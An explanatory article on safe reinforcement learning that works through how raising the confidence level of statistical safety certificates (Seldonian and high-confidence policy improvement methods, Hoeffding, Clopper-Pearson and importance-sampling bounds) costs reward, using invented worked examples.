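# How the required confidence level changes the reward lost to safety certification in reinforcement learning

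## What a safety certificate is and how it can cost reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that determines what to do in each situation, or how likely each possible action is. Researchers have trained policies to pick web advertisements, set insulin doses for simulated patients, and steer simulated robots. A policy that earns high reward on average can still do harm, so the subfield of safe reinforcement learning adds constraints to the goal of earning reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

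One way to enforce such a constraint is to test a policy statistically before deployment and use it only if the data show, at a stated confidence such as 95 or 99.9 percent, that it meets a safety limit. A safety certificate is a statement that the policy meets the limit at that confidence, backed by a confidence bound computed from the data. Requiring more confidence from the same data can reduce reward because fewer policies pass, and some of the rejected policies are safe and would earn more reward than the one that stays in use.

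### Policies, episodes, return and cost

Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe systems built at Adobe that choose which offer to show a visitor to a website. The policy picks an offer based on what the system knows about the visitor. The reward is 1 if the visitor accepts and 0 otherwise. An episode (often called a "trajectory" in the technical literature) is one visitor's whole history with the site, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The business cares about the average return over all the visitors who might come. Nobody can observe that average, so the business must estimate it from a finite number of episodes, with some error.

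Each step of an episode can carry a cost as well as a reward, and an episode is unsafe when its total cost exceeds a set budget. A policy can avoid every violation by ending each episode immediately, which *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calls "safe but useless". The paper therefore counts an episode as a failure if it exceeds the budget or leaves the task undone. A safety limit can cap the share of episodes that fail or the average cost, or it can set a minimum average return.

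### The procedure, step by step

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the procedure that much later work follows. The user supplies a batch of episodes from policies already in use, a minimum average return, and an allowed error probability δ. The confidence level is 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 means 95 percent confidence.

1. Divide the episodes. One fifth go into a training set and four fifths into a test set.
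2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy. The search does not just take the policy with the highest predicted return. For each policy it predicts the bound that the later test would produce, and it picks the best performer among those that look likely to pass.
3. From the test set, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return. Because other policies generated the episodes, this step uses importance sampling, which reweights old data to estimate how a new policy would have done.
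4. If the bound reaches the floor, return the candidate. If it falls short, return "no solution found", and the fallback policy (the one already running) stays in place.

The steps are the same for a ceiling on cost or failures, except that the test uses an upper bound, which must stay below the ceiling. The margin is the distance between the estimate and the bound. To pass, a candidate's estimate must clear the limit by more than this margin, which grows with the confidence level and shrinks as data accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split, search and test to language models.

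Why divide the data at all, when every episode is precious? The 2015 paper answers with a two-policy example. Suppose the search covers only two policies and tests both on all the data. Each test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability up to δ. The system as a whole goes wrong whenever either test does, so its error rate can reach 2δ. Real searches cover thousands of policies, and at that point the guarantee is worth nothing. Put less formally, the policy that looks best on a set of data is partly the one that got luckiest on it, and testing it on the same data counts the luck twice. Fresh data remove the problem. (Dividing δ among all the policies would also work, but it widens every margin.)

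The split also leaves fewer episodes for finding a good candidate and for narrowing the margin in the final test. Thomas and colleagues found that, with few episodes, the search tends to overfit, settling on a policy that is predicted to pass the test easily but then fails. So "no solution found" can mean that there was too little evidence or that the search chose a bad candidate, and the output looks the same in both cases.

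### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Compare two claims about a policy:

- "99.9 percent sure that at most 5 percent of episodes fail."
- "95 percent sure that at most 0.1 percent fail."

"99.9 percent safe" could loosely describe either a certificate with 99.9 percent confidence or one with a 0.1 percent limit on the failure rate, but the two require very different amounts of data. In the most favorable case, the test consists of independent episodes and none of them fails. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time gets through n episodes without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 59 episodes and below 0.1 percent at 135. So with a 5 percent limit, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent takes a little more than twice the data. Keeping the confidence at 95 percent and tightening the limit to 0.1 percent takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, about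 fifty times as many as the original 59.

GS and colleagues explicitly distinguish the confidence level, which deals with uncertainty in the estimate, from the limit, which encodes how much risk the deployer will tolerate. *SMC-ES* (2026), on the automated design of control policies, uses ε for the permitted probability of a violation and δ for the permitted probability that the guarantee itself is wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), however, illustrates a user's constraint with the phrase "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", which on its own could describe either number.

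The third number is the amount of data, which is a resource, while the other two are demands. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) shows its effect in a simulation of type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, an episode is one day, and the limit is that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the current policy. The paper's algorithm never broke the limit in 200 simulated trials, whereas a comparison algorithm with no safety test often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised that. But the safe algorithm began returning new policies only after one to five months of data, and the simulated patient stayed on the old dosing until then.

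### Two kinds of lost reward

For example, a delivery robot's current policy might earn an average of 60 points per episode. Of two new policies, a fast one earns 90 points but fails in 9 percent of episodes, while a careful one earns 80 and fails in 2 percent. The limit on the failure rate is 5 percent.

Someone who knew all these figures would reject the fast policy and deploy the careful one, giving up 10 points. These 10 points are the reward lost to the constraint, and neither more data nor a different confidence level would change that amount.

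The operator does not know these figures, however, and has to test. Suppose the careful policy is the candidate and runs for 200 test episodes. At 95 percent confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard bound on a failure rate, stays under 5 percent only if at most four episodes fail. The careful policy fails four times on average, so it passes about 63 percent of the time. In the other 37 percent, the test returns "no solution found" and the robot goes on earning 60 instead of 80. The reward lost to certification is therefore 7.4 points on average (20 × 0.37). At 99.9 percent confidence, with the same policy and limit, the test allows at most one failure. The careful policy then passes about 9 percent of the time, and the average loss rises to about 18 of a possible 20 points. With 2,000 test episodes instead of 200, the loss would almost disappear, even at 99.9 percent confidence.

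The 63 and 9 percent in this example are the probabilities that a policy which meets the limit passes the test. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test. It depends on the data, δ, and how far inside the limit the policy lies, and a guarantee about δ does not constrain it.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify a set of training episodes instead of a finished policy. With 200 labelled episodes and δ = 0.1, they tried to certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes were unsafe. The procedure issued a certificate on four of fifteen benchmark tasks and none on the other eleven. Some of those eleven refusals may have been correct and lost no reward, since there may have been no available selection that met the limit. A reader could not tell from the guarantee alone that the procedure would refuse on most tasks.

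Certification can also reduce reward when a policy passes the safety test. The candidate search looks for policies that it predicts will pass, so a higher confidence level steers it towards policies well inside the safety limit. These may earn less reward than another safe policy closer to the limit.

### What the confidence level does not promise

The δ in a safety guarantee describes the procedure that produces the policy. If one drew a large number of complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly a fraction δ of the resulting solutions would break the limit, according to the supplement to Thomas and colleagues' 2019 paper. "99.9 percent confidence" therefore does not mean that a particular policy has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe. A particular policy either meets the limit or does not, so its probability of being safe, in the sense the guarantee uses, is 0 or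 1.

Haroon and Fleming note that their guarantee bounds the probability that a policy is both certified and unsafe. The probability that a certified policy is unsafe can be higher than δ, and the difference matters most when certificates are rare. As an invented example, suppose a company runs the procedure 1,000 times at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). In 900 runs the candidate is just barely unsafe and passes with probability 5 percent, which gives 45 false certificates. In the other 100 runs the candidate is safe and passes with probability 60 percent, which gives 60 true certificates. False certificates occur in only 4.5 percent of runs, which is within the 5 percent limit, but they make up 45 of the 105 certificates, or 43 percent. A low pass probability for safe policies therefore wastes good policies and makes the certificates that are issued less trustworthy.

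δ is a worst case that applies to policies right at the limit. The fast robot policy, with its 9 percent failure rate, would pass the 200-episode test at 95 percent confidence only about once in 20,000 attempts.

These guarantees assume that deployment resembles the data. The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues assumes a stationary environment, and they warn that its guarantees are only approximate when the environment is not stationary. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent gives more protection against an unlucky sample but does not address a change in the environment.

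### The Seldonian framework

The general form of the idea comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They named their framework after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and it covers machine learning in general, with reinforcement learning as one case. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when a solution breaks the limit, and an allowed error probability δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

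Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns. Among the algorithms that satisfy this, the designer looks for one that scores well on an ordinary objective such as average return. With several limits, each gets its own g and its own δ.

The constraint applies to the algorithm, and only the data is random, so the user can set a limit without knowing which policies satisfy it. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the reward, which requires someone to choose the penalty's weight. Thomas and colleagues argue that a user has no good way to choose it, because the effect of a given weight depends on facts about the problem that only further analysis would reveal. A limit is in units the user already understands. This argument seems right for the limit, but less obviously so for δ, which the user must also choose.

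A Seldonian algorithm must be able to return "no solution found", since the user may ask for something impossible or something the data cannot support. According to *AI Safety*, a web page from the University of Massachusetts group behind the framework, an algorithm required to be certain would be unable to act. The formal definition counts "no solution found" as safe (the 2017 text prints the definition's inequality the wrong way round; the 2019 supplement has it right). This makes sense when a tolerable fallback policy exists, but the 2017 paper acknowledges that the framework may not be usable when some new decision has to be made.

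Because refusal counts as safe, an algorithm that ignores the data and always answers "no solution found" satisfies every limit at every confidence level, including 100 percent, but never improves anything. The same paper acknowledges this problem and proposes that the objective give such an algorithm a low score, so that designers look for ones that decline less often. The guarantee itself does not enforce this, and two algorithms with the same 99.9 percent guarantee can differ in reward by the entire gain that was available. Readers can learn little from a report of zero violations unless they also know how often the algorithm returned a new policy and how much reward those policies earned.

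## One set of policies tested at 95, 99 and 99.9 percent

This section uses an invented example, with results calculated by simple arithmetic. A company has trained a range of policies and can run 5,000 independent test episodes. The data and the safety limit stay fixed while the confidence level rises from 95 to 99 to 99.9 percent, so any loss of reward comes from requiring more confidence. The size of that loss depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the average safety cost or to the share of episodes that fail.

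### A limit on average cost

Suppose each episode produces a cost between 0 and 1, and the true average cost must not exceed 0.5. The company runs one candidate for 5,000 episodes and computes the average. How far below 0.5 that average must be depends on the required confidence level.

The Hoeffding bound answers this while assuming only that the episodes are independent and that the costs have a known range. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum of n independent quantities. The chance that the sum misses its expected value by t or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the smallest and largest values that the i-th quantity can take. Here every range is 1, so the denominator is simply n. An error of ε in the average is an error of nε in the sum, and putting t = nε gives

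Pr(measured average is too low by ε or more) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

This is the dangerous direction, in which a policy looks cheaper than it is. The company tolerates such an error with probability δ, so it sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for ε:

exp(−2nε²) = δ

2nε² = ln(1/δ)

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The result is the margin. With 5,000 episodes it is 0.017 at 95 percent confidence, 0.021 at 99 percent and 0.026 at 99.9 percent. So a candidate passes at 95 percent if its measured cost is at most about 0.483, and at 99.9 percent if it is at most about 0.474. (If costs ran from 0 to 100 instead, each margin would be a hundred times as wide.)

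*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) applies the same inversion to a two-sided interval, which splits δ in two and replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula above with ln(2/δ). At 95 percent, the two-sided version needs 23 percent more episodes for the same margin. A safety test needs only one side, because overestimating a policy's cost can't make the test pass an unsafe policy.

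To turn the margin into lost reward, suppose that the company can choose from a continuous range of policies and that, near the limit, each extra 0.01 of average cost buys one more point of reward. A policy with a true cost of exactly 0.5 would earn 90 points. It meets the limit, but it has almost no chance of passing the test. The company has to retreat to a policy whose cost is lower by about the margin, and it gives up 1.7 points at 95 percent, 2.1 at 99 percent and 2.6 at 99.9 percent. In general,

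reward lost to certification ≈ margin × reward gained per unit of cost.

Raising the required confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore reduces the reward by less than one point out of 90. Even lowering the allowed error to one in a billion would widen the margin only to 0.046, for a total loss of 4.6 points.

These figures slightly understate the losses, because a policy whose true cost is exactly one margin below the limit passes only about half the time. If the costs vary as much as their range permits (a standard deviation of 0.5), the average over 5,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.007, and a policy needs a true cost another 0.009 below the limit to have a 90 percent chance of passing. This raises the losses to 2.6, 3.1 and 3.5 points. The increase is 0.9 points at every confidence level, so the difference between 95 and 99.9 percent does not change.

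The assumption of a continuous range matters more. Suppose the company has only one candidate, with a true average cost of 0.48, and can't make a slightly more cautious version. With the same variable costs, this policy passes about 65 percent of the time at 95 percent confidence, 42 percent at 99 and 19 percent at 99.9. The margin grows by less than 0.01, but that is enough to move the cutoff past this policy's average cost. If the fallback policy earns much less, the expected loss is large. Tightening a bound on an average loses little reward only when a slightly more cautious policy earns nearly as much as the one that no longer passes.

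### A limit on how often episodes fail

Now suppose that each episode either fails or does not, and that the true failure rate must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Call this limit p*. The easiest case is again a test in which nothing fails, which a policy exactly at the limit passes with probability (1 − p*)ⁿ. For the test to pass such a policy no more often than δ,

(1 − p*)ⁿ ≤ δ

n · ln(1 − p*) ≤ ln δ

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p*)

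The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − p*) is negative. For p* = 0.001, the formula requires 2,995 episodes at 95 percent confidence, 4,603 at 99 percent and 6,905 at 99.9 percent. The company has 5,000 episodes, so it cannot certify any policy at 99.9 percent confidence, even one that never fails.

When some episodes fail, the company needs the Clopper–Pearson bound. Given k failures in n episodes, this bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ. At higher rates, that probability is lower. GS and colleagues compute the bound from the inverse of the beta distribution, but the company can make a pass-or-fail decision without the inverse by calculating the probability of k or fewer failures at a failure rate of p*. The bound is at or below p* if and only if this probability is at most δ.

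In 5,000 episodes, a policy that fails once in 1,000 has no failures with probability 0.67 percent, at most one with probability 4.0 percent, and at most two with probability 12.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence the company can accept one failure, since 4.0 is below 5 and 12.5 is not. At 99 percent it can accept none. At 99.9 percent even 5,000 episodes without a failure are not enough, because 0.67 percent is more than the permitted 0.1 percent.

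Suppose the company has four policies, all truly safe. Their failure rates are 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 in 10,000, and they earn 70, 80, 90 and 100 points. The company picks one, tests it, and deploys it if it passes. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy, which earns 50. Each cell below gives the expected reward from picking that policy, with the pass probability in brackets and the best choice in each column in bold.

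| Failures per 10,000 | Reward | 5,000 episodes, 95% | 5,000, 99% | 5,000, 99.9% | 10,000 episodes, 95% | 10,000, 99% | 10,000, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 69.5 (97%) | 65.6 (78%) | 50 (0%) | 70.0 (>99%) | 69.7 (99%) | 68.2 (91%) |
| 1 | 80 | 77.3 (91%) | **68.2** (61%) | 50 (0%) | 79.9 (>99%) | **77.6** (92%) | **72.1** (74%) |
| 2 | 90 | **79.4** (74%) | 64.7 (37%) | 50 (0%) | **87.9** (95%) | 77.1 (68%) | 66.2 (41%) |
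| 5 | 100 | 64.4 (29%) | 54.1 (8%) | 50 (0%) | 72.0 (44%) | 56.2 (12%) | 52.0 (4%) |
| Failures accepted | | 1 | 0 | no pass possible | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With perfect knowledge, the company would deploy the 100-point policy, so any shortfall from 100 is reward lost to certification. With 5,000 episodes, the loss is about 21 points at 95 percent confidence, 32 at 99 percent and 50 at 99.9 percent. With 10,000 episodes, the losses are about 12, 22 and 28 points.

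The company loses reward by submitting a policy below the best one and by failing the test. At 95 percent and 5,000 episodes, its best choice is the 90-point policy. It gives up 10 points by not submitting the 100-point policy, and loses another 11 on average because the 90-point policy fails the test about a quarter of the time. At 99 percent, the 80-point policy is the better choice. The company then gives up 20 points and loses another 12 on average through failed tests. The 100-point policy isn't worth submitting in any of the six columns, although its failure rate is half the limit.

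These numbers are also optimistic, because they hold only if the company knows the true failure rates well enough to pick the right candidate. A search on limited training data would sometimes pick the wrong one.

Instead of choosing one policy to test, the company could run 5,000 episodes on each of the four and deploy the most rewarding policy that passes. To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, it would use the union bound, which gives each test an allowed error of 1.25 percent. At that level, a policy that fails even once in its 5,000 episodes does not pass. The expected reward is about 82 points, and the testing takes four times as many episodes as testing one policy. Running all 20,000 episodes on the 90-point policy would have yielded almost exactly 90.

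Failures come in whole numbers, so the reward falls in steps as the confidence level rises. With 5,000 episodes, the company can accept one failure at confidence levels from 95 up to 95.96 percent and no failures from there up to 99.33 percent. Above that, no policy can pass. A company that requires 96 percent expects the same 68 points as one that requires 99.3 percent, so it has no reason to choose the lower level. Going from 99.3 to 99.4 percent lowers the expected reward by 18 points.

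The expected reward also rises in steps when the confidence level is fixed and the number of test episodes grows. At 99.9 percent confidence, the company must use the fallback, which earns 50 points, if it has 6,904 episodes, but one more episode raises the best expected reward to 65. At 99 percent, 10,000 episodes are slightly too few to allow a third failure, because a policy at the limit would have three or fewer failures with probability 1.03 percent, just above the 1 percent permitted. Another 42 episodes are enough to allow it, which raises the expected reward from about 78 to 84. It is therefore useful to check where the nearest step lies before settling on a round number of test episodes.

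### How the requirements grow with confidence

Judging by the two limits, a higher confidence level seems to increase the requirement only a little for averages but a lot for rare failures. The table shows how much each requirement grows when the confidence level rises from 95 percent.

| Quantity | To 99% | To 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, Hoeffding bound | 1.24 times | 1.52 times |
| Margin, normal approximation | 1.41 times | 1.88 times |
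| Episodes for a fixed margin, Hoeffding bound | 1.54 times | 2.3 times |
| Episodes for a fixed margin, normal approximation | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Failure-free episodes for a fixed failure limit | 1.54 times | 2.3 times |

The Hoeffding rows follow from the formula for the margin. The number of episodes needed is proportional to ln(1/δ), so going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence multiplies it by ln(1,000)/ln(20), or 2.3. The margin grows by the square root of that, 1.52. The normal approximation treats the measured average as if it followed a bell curve. Its margin is 1.64 standard deviations at 95 percent confidence, 2.33 at 99 and 3.09 at 99.9. From 95 to 99.9 percent, the margin therefore grows by a factor of 1.88, and the number of episodes needed grows by the square of that, 3.5.

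The Hoeffding margin is wider than the normal approximation's at every confidence level, but it is less sensitive to the level because it is proportionally widest at the low ones. When costs are as variable as possible, Hoeffding takes 2.2 times as many episodes as the normal approximation at 95 percent and only 1.4 times as many at 99.9 percent. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves a similar result for a corrected version of the Wilson score interval, which is built on the bell curve. For fine precision, Hoeffding always needs more samples than the corrected interval, but its disadvantage shrinks as the required confidence rises. Mathematicians have known for some time that Hoeffding's original inequalities are loose. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), the first improvement came in 1995, when Talagrand supplied some missing factors.

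The margin grows by a factor of only 1.52 partly because it is already wide at 95 percent. A company should still switch to a tighter method, because its margins will be narrower at every confidence level, even though they will grow faster, by a factor of up to 1.88. The normal approximation, however, can be poor far out in the tails, where a 99.9 percent bound lies, especially if a few episodes have much higher costs than the rest.

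The last row of the table goes against the simple moral. The failure-free test needs 2.3 times the episodes at 99.9 percent, exactly the Hoeffding factor and well below the 3.5 of the normal approximation. Nor does the factor depend on how rare the failures have to be. Here are the failure-free episodes required for three limits:

| Failure limit | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
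| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Across any row of the table, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies the requirement by 2.3. Each step down multiplies it by ten. When the failure limit p* is small, ln(1 − p*) is almost exactly −p*, so the requirement is close to ln(1/δ)/p*. It therefore grows in proportion to 1/p* but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed error.

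*Understanding Understanding* (2024) reaches the same rule while proposing a statistical test of whether a question-answering system understands a subject. The test limits the rate of ridiculous answers to 0.00052. At 95 percent confidence, 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer are too few to show that a system meets this limit, but 10,000 are enough. The paper notes that a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many questions. At $10 per human judgement, it puts the cost of a 10,000-question test at six figures, to be paid again whenever someone retrains the model. By the formula above, raising the confidence level to 99.9 percent would multiply this cost by about 2.3, while making the limit ten times stricter would multiply it by ten.

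Rare-failure certificates are thus hard to obtain mostly because the failures are rare. But in the four-policy example, the reward fell from 79 to 50 even though the failure limit stayed at 1 in 1,000. The change in δ lowered the reward in two ways.

If a test has too few episodes, no policy can pass it, however safe the policy is. With a limit of 0.5 on average cost, this happens below 6 episodes at 95 percent confidence and below 14 at 99.9 percent, because the Hoeffding margin is then larger than the distance between the limit and a cost of zero. Real tests are longer than that, so the minimum doesn't affect them. With a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, which is much closer to zero, the minimums rise to 2,995 and 6,905 episodes. Real tests are run at these sizes, so an ordinary increase in the confidence level can make one impossible to pass.

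The other was the fall in pass probability. Suppose that the company runs the shortest failure-free test that the confidence level permits. A policy whose true failure rate is p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Substituting n = ln δ / ln(1 − p*) and using the same approximation for small rates gives

pass probability ≈ δ^(p/p*).

At a given confidence level, a policy's chance of passing depends only on the ratio of its failure rate to the limit. A policy right at the limit passes with probability δ, as it should. One that fails half as often as the limit permits passes with probability √δ, which is 22 percent at 95 percent confidence, 10 percent at 99 and 3 percent at 99.9. One that fails a tenth as often as the limit permits passes 74, 63 and 50 percent of the time at those three levels.

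By the same formula, a policy has at least a 90 percent chance of passing only if p/p* is no more than ln(0.9)/ln(δ). Its failure rate must therefore be about 28 times lower than the limit at 95 percent confidence, 44 times lower at 99 percent and 66 times lower at 99.9 percent. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, a policy tested at 99.9 percent confidence can fail only about once in 66,000. Even a 50 percent chance of passing requires a failure rate about 4 times lower than the limit at 95 percent confidence and 10 times lower at 99.9 percent. Whenever a riskier but acceptable policy fails the test, the company loses the extra reward that policy would have earned.

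This happens because the company ran the shortest possible test. The remedy is a longer test that tolerates some failures. GS and colleagues tabulate the required test lengths for a 5 percent failure limit at 90 percent confidence. A test that allows no failures needs 45 episodes, one that allows a single failure needs 77, and one that allows two needs 105. Allowing ten failures requires 306 episodes, and allowing a hundred requires 2,275. The acceptable share of failures rises from zero at 45 episodes to 1.3 percent at 77, 3.3 percent at 306 and 4.4 percent at 2,275, so longer tests give policies closer to the limit a chance of passing.

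The same calculation can be applied to the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. The 100-point policy fails half as often as this limit allows. To give it a 90 percent chance of passing, the company needs roughly 25,500 episodes at 95 percent confidence and 59,000 at 99.9 percent, again a ratio of about 2.3. With enough data to begin with, higher confidence for rare failures requires a somewhat longer test. The losses in the table are large because the data was held fixed at a size that was barely adequate at 95 percent.

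GS and colleagues sensibly suggest saving episodes by starting with a small test and extending it only while a pass still looks feasible. However, applying the ordinary thresholds at every look breaks the guarantee. Suppose the company certifies a policy if it has no failures in 2,995 episodes, and otherwise continues to 4,742 episodes and certifies it if it has had only one failure in total. Each is a valid 95 percent test on its own, but together they have a 7.6 percent chance of certifying a policy exactly at the limit, because the policy has two chances to pass. To keep the guarantee when extending a test, the company must divide δ between the looks or use a bound designed to hold at all of them. Either makes the thresholds slightly stricter.

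### Why the Hoeffding bound fails for rare failures

The Hoeffding bound also applies to failure rates, because each failure is recorded as 0 or 1, but it is too loose to be of much use. With 5,000 episodes at 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.017, so even a policy that never failed would get an upper bound of 1.7 percent, which is 17 times the company's limit.

To bring the Hoeffding margin down to 0.001, the company needs ln(1/δ)/(2 × 0.001²) episodes, or about 1.5 million at 95 percent confidence. The failure-free formula requires 2,995 episodes to support the same claim, also with no failures. At any confidence level, the Hoeffding bound requires about 1/(2p*) times as many episodes as the failure-free formula, or 10 times as many for a 5 percent limit and 500 times as many for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

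The reason is that the Hoeffding bound ignores how much the outcomes vary. It assumes the worst case, in which half the episodes score 0, half score 1 and the variance is 0.25. When failures occur once in 1,000 episodes, the variance is only about 0.001, and the average can be estimated from much less data. According to *Understanding Understanding*, the better bounds narrow with the square root of the number of samples when the rate is near one half, as Hoeffding's does, but almost in proportion to the number of samples when the rate is near zero. For its limit of 0.00052, the paper reports that a Hoeffding test would take over ten million questions. Its version of the formula omits a factor of 2, and the correct figure is about 5.5 million, which is still far more than the fewer than 10,000 required with a better bound.

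The Hoeffding bound has no compensating advantage here. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval lies inside the Hoeffding interval for every number of episodes and failures. Meggendorfer and colleagues add that the Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its promised confidence for every true failure rate and does especially well near 0 and 1. They also note that its nickname, the "exact" interval, is a little misleading because the real confidence is often higher than the stated one. For example, a policy at the limit passes the company's 95 percent test with 5,000 episodes 4.0 percent of the time instead of 5, and its 99 percent test 0.67 percent of the time instead of 1.

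Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary, but the Wald interval, the textbook normal interval for a proportion, can give one that is too narrow. It estimates the standard deviation from the observed failure rate, so if no episode fails, both the estimate and the margin are zero. Ten episodes without a failure would then certify any failure limit at any confidence level. Raising the level from 95 to 99.9 percent would lose no reward, but only because the certificate would be worthless. GS and colleagues reject the Wald interval for this kind of work because its real confidence falls well short of the stated level when failure rates are close to 0 or 1.

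## Mountain Car and web advertising: guarantees on average return

The company in the invented example could run its candidate policy 5,000 times and record the results. A bank testing a new way of choosing advertisements often can't, because the safety test is supposed to prevent untested policies from running on real customers. It has only the episodes that its current policy produced. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the 2015 paper in which Thomas and colleagues set out the procedure of splitting, searching and testing, shows how to compute a lower bound on a new policy's average return from such data. The margin is much wider than in the last section, and its width depends more on which bound the tester picks than on the confidence level.

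### Why a few episodes dominate the estimate

Importance sampling multiplies the return of each recorded episode by a weight. The weight compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded actions:

weight = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s, and T is the number of steps. The weights give more importance to actions that the new policy favors than to those it avoids. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of what the new policy would earn, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If it never took some of them, the estimate tends to be too low, which is the safer error when testing whether the return is high enough.

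The trouble comes from multiplying so many ratios together. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possible actions, A and B. The old policy picks each with equal probability, and the new one picks A 90 percent of the time. Each A multiplies the episode's weight by 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.2. An ordinary episode with five of each gets a weight of 0.006. One episode in 1,024 consists entirely of As and gets a weight of 357. The weights average exactly 1 in the long run, but more than a third of that average comes from these all-A episodes. A test set of 720 episodes has about an even chance of containing none of them.

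Such a distribution has a heavy upper tail, and longer episodes make the problem worse. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a simulated sailing problem with episodes of only 20 steps, they report a largest weight of about 600 million.

### Three lower bounds

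Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, but the weighted returns can be far larger than 1. This rules out the Hoeffding bound, because its margin is proportional to the range. In the ten-step example the range is 357, so with 720 test episodes at 95 percent confidence the margin would be about 16, while the best possible policy earns 1.

Their first bound is a concentration inequality (a bound on how far an average can stray from its true value) designed for heavy upper tails. It starts by clipping every weighted return that exceeds a threshold c down to c. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the real one. With m test episodes, the bound is

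average of clipped returns − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the clipped returns. The algorithm sets aside one twentieth of the test data to choose the c that promises the highest bound.

Both terms of the margin depend on the allowed error δ. The first also depends on how much the returns vary and is proportional to the square root of ln(2/δ), so it grows by a factor of 1.44 when the confidence level rises from 95 to 99.9 percent. The second also depends on the clipping threshold c and is proportional to ln(2/δ), so it grows by a factor of 2.06. With 720 test episodes and c = 10, the second term is 0.12 at 95 percent, 0.17 at 99 percent and 0.25 at 99.9 percent. If the clipped returns have a standard deviation of 1, the first term adds 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 at those same levels.

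These amounts are large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the current policy earns 0.65 and the new one has to match it, the clipped average must reach 0.87 at 95 percent confidence and 1.04 at 99.9 percent. No policy's true average return can exceed 1. Raising the confidence level can therefore also make a limit on average return practically impossible to certify, if the margin is already wide enough.

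Choosing c again at each confidence level reduces this effect, because a smaller c shrinks both terms, though it also cuts off more of the return. Suppose every episode in the ten-step example has a return of 1, so the new policy's true average return is also 1. With 720 typical test episodes, the best c at 95 percent confidence is about 4.4, which gives a lower bound of 0.16. At 99.9 percent, the best c is about 1.5 and the bound is 0.06. Raising the confidence level lowers the bound by 0.10, but the bound was already 0.84 below the true average at 95 percent.

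The second bound uses Student's t-test, which relies on the bell curve in the same way as the normal approximation:

average − t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation without clipping, and t is a multiplier from a standard table. For 720 episodes, t is 1.65 at 95 percent confidence and 3.10 at 99.9 percent. The bell curve is a good approximation when m is large enough, but a heavy tail can require a very large m. The error tends to be on the cautious side. If the rare, heavily weighted episodes are missing from the data, the average is too low. If one does appear, with a weighted return X much larger than the rest, it adds X/m to the average but about 1.65X/m to the margin, so the bound falls even though the evidence for the policy has improved. At 99.9 percent confidence, the same episode adds about 3.1X/m to the margin, which makes the drop in the bound about three times as large.

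The third is the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. It draws m returns at random from the m observed ones, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 2,000 times and uses the spread of the averages, corrected for bias and skew, to estimate the uncertainty in the average of the observed returns. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the observed returns are representative of those that could have occurred.

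Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on artificial data from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. They computed 95 percent lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often the bound was above the true average. The concentration inequality's bound was never too high. The t-test's bound was too high less often than the allowed 5 percent with small samples, and approached that rate with larger ones. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5 percent at every sample size.

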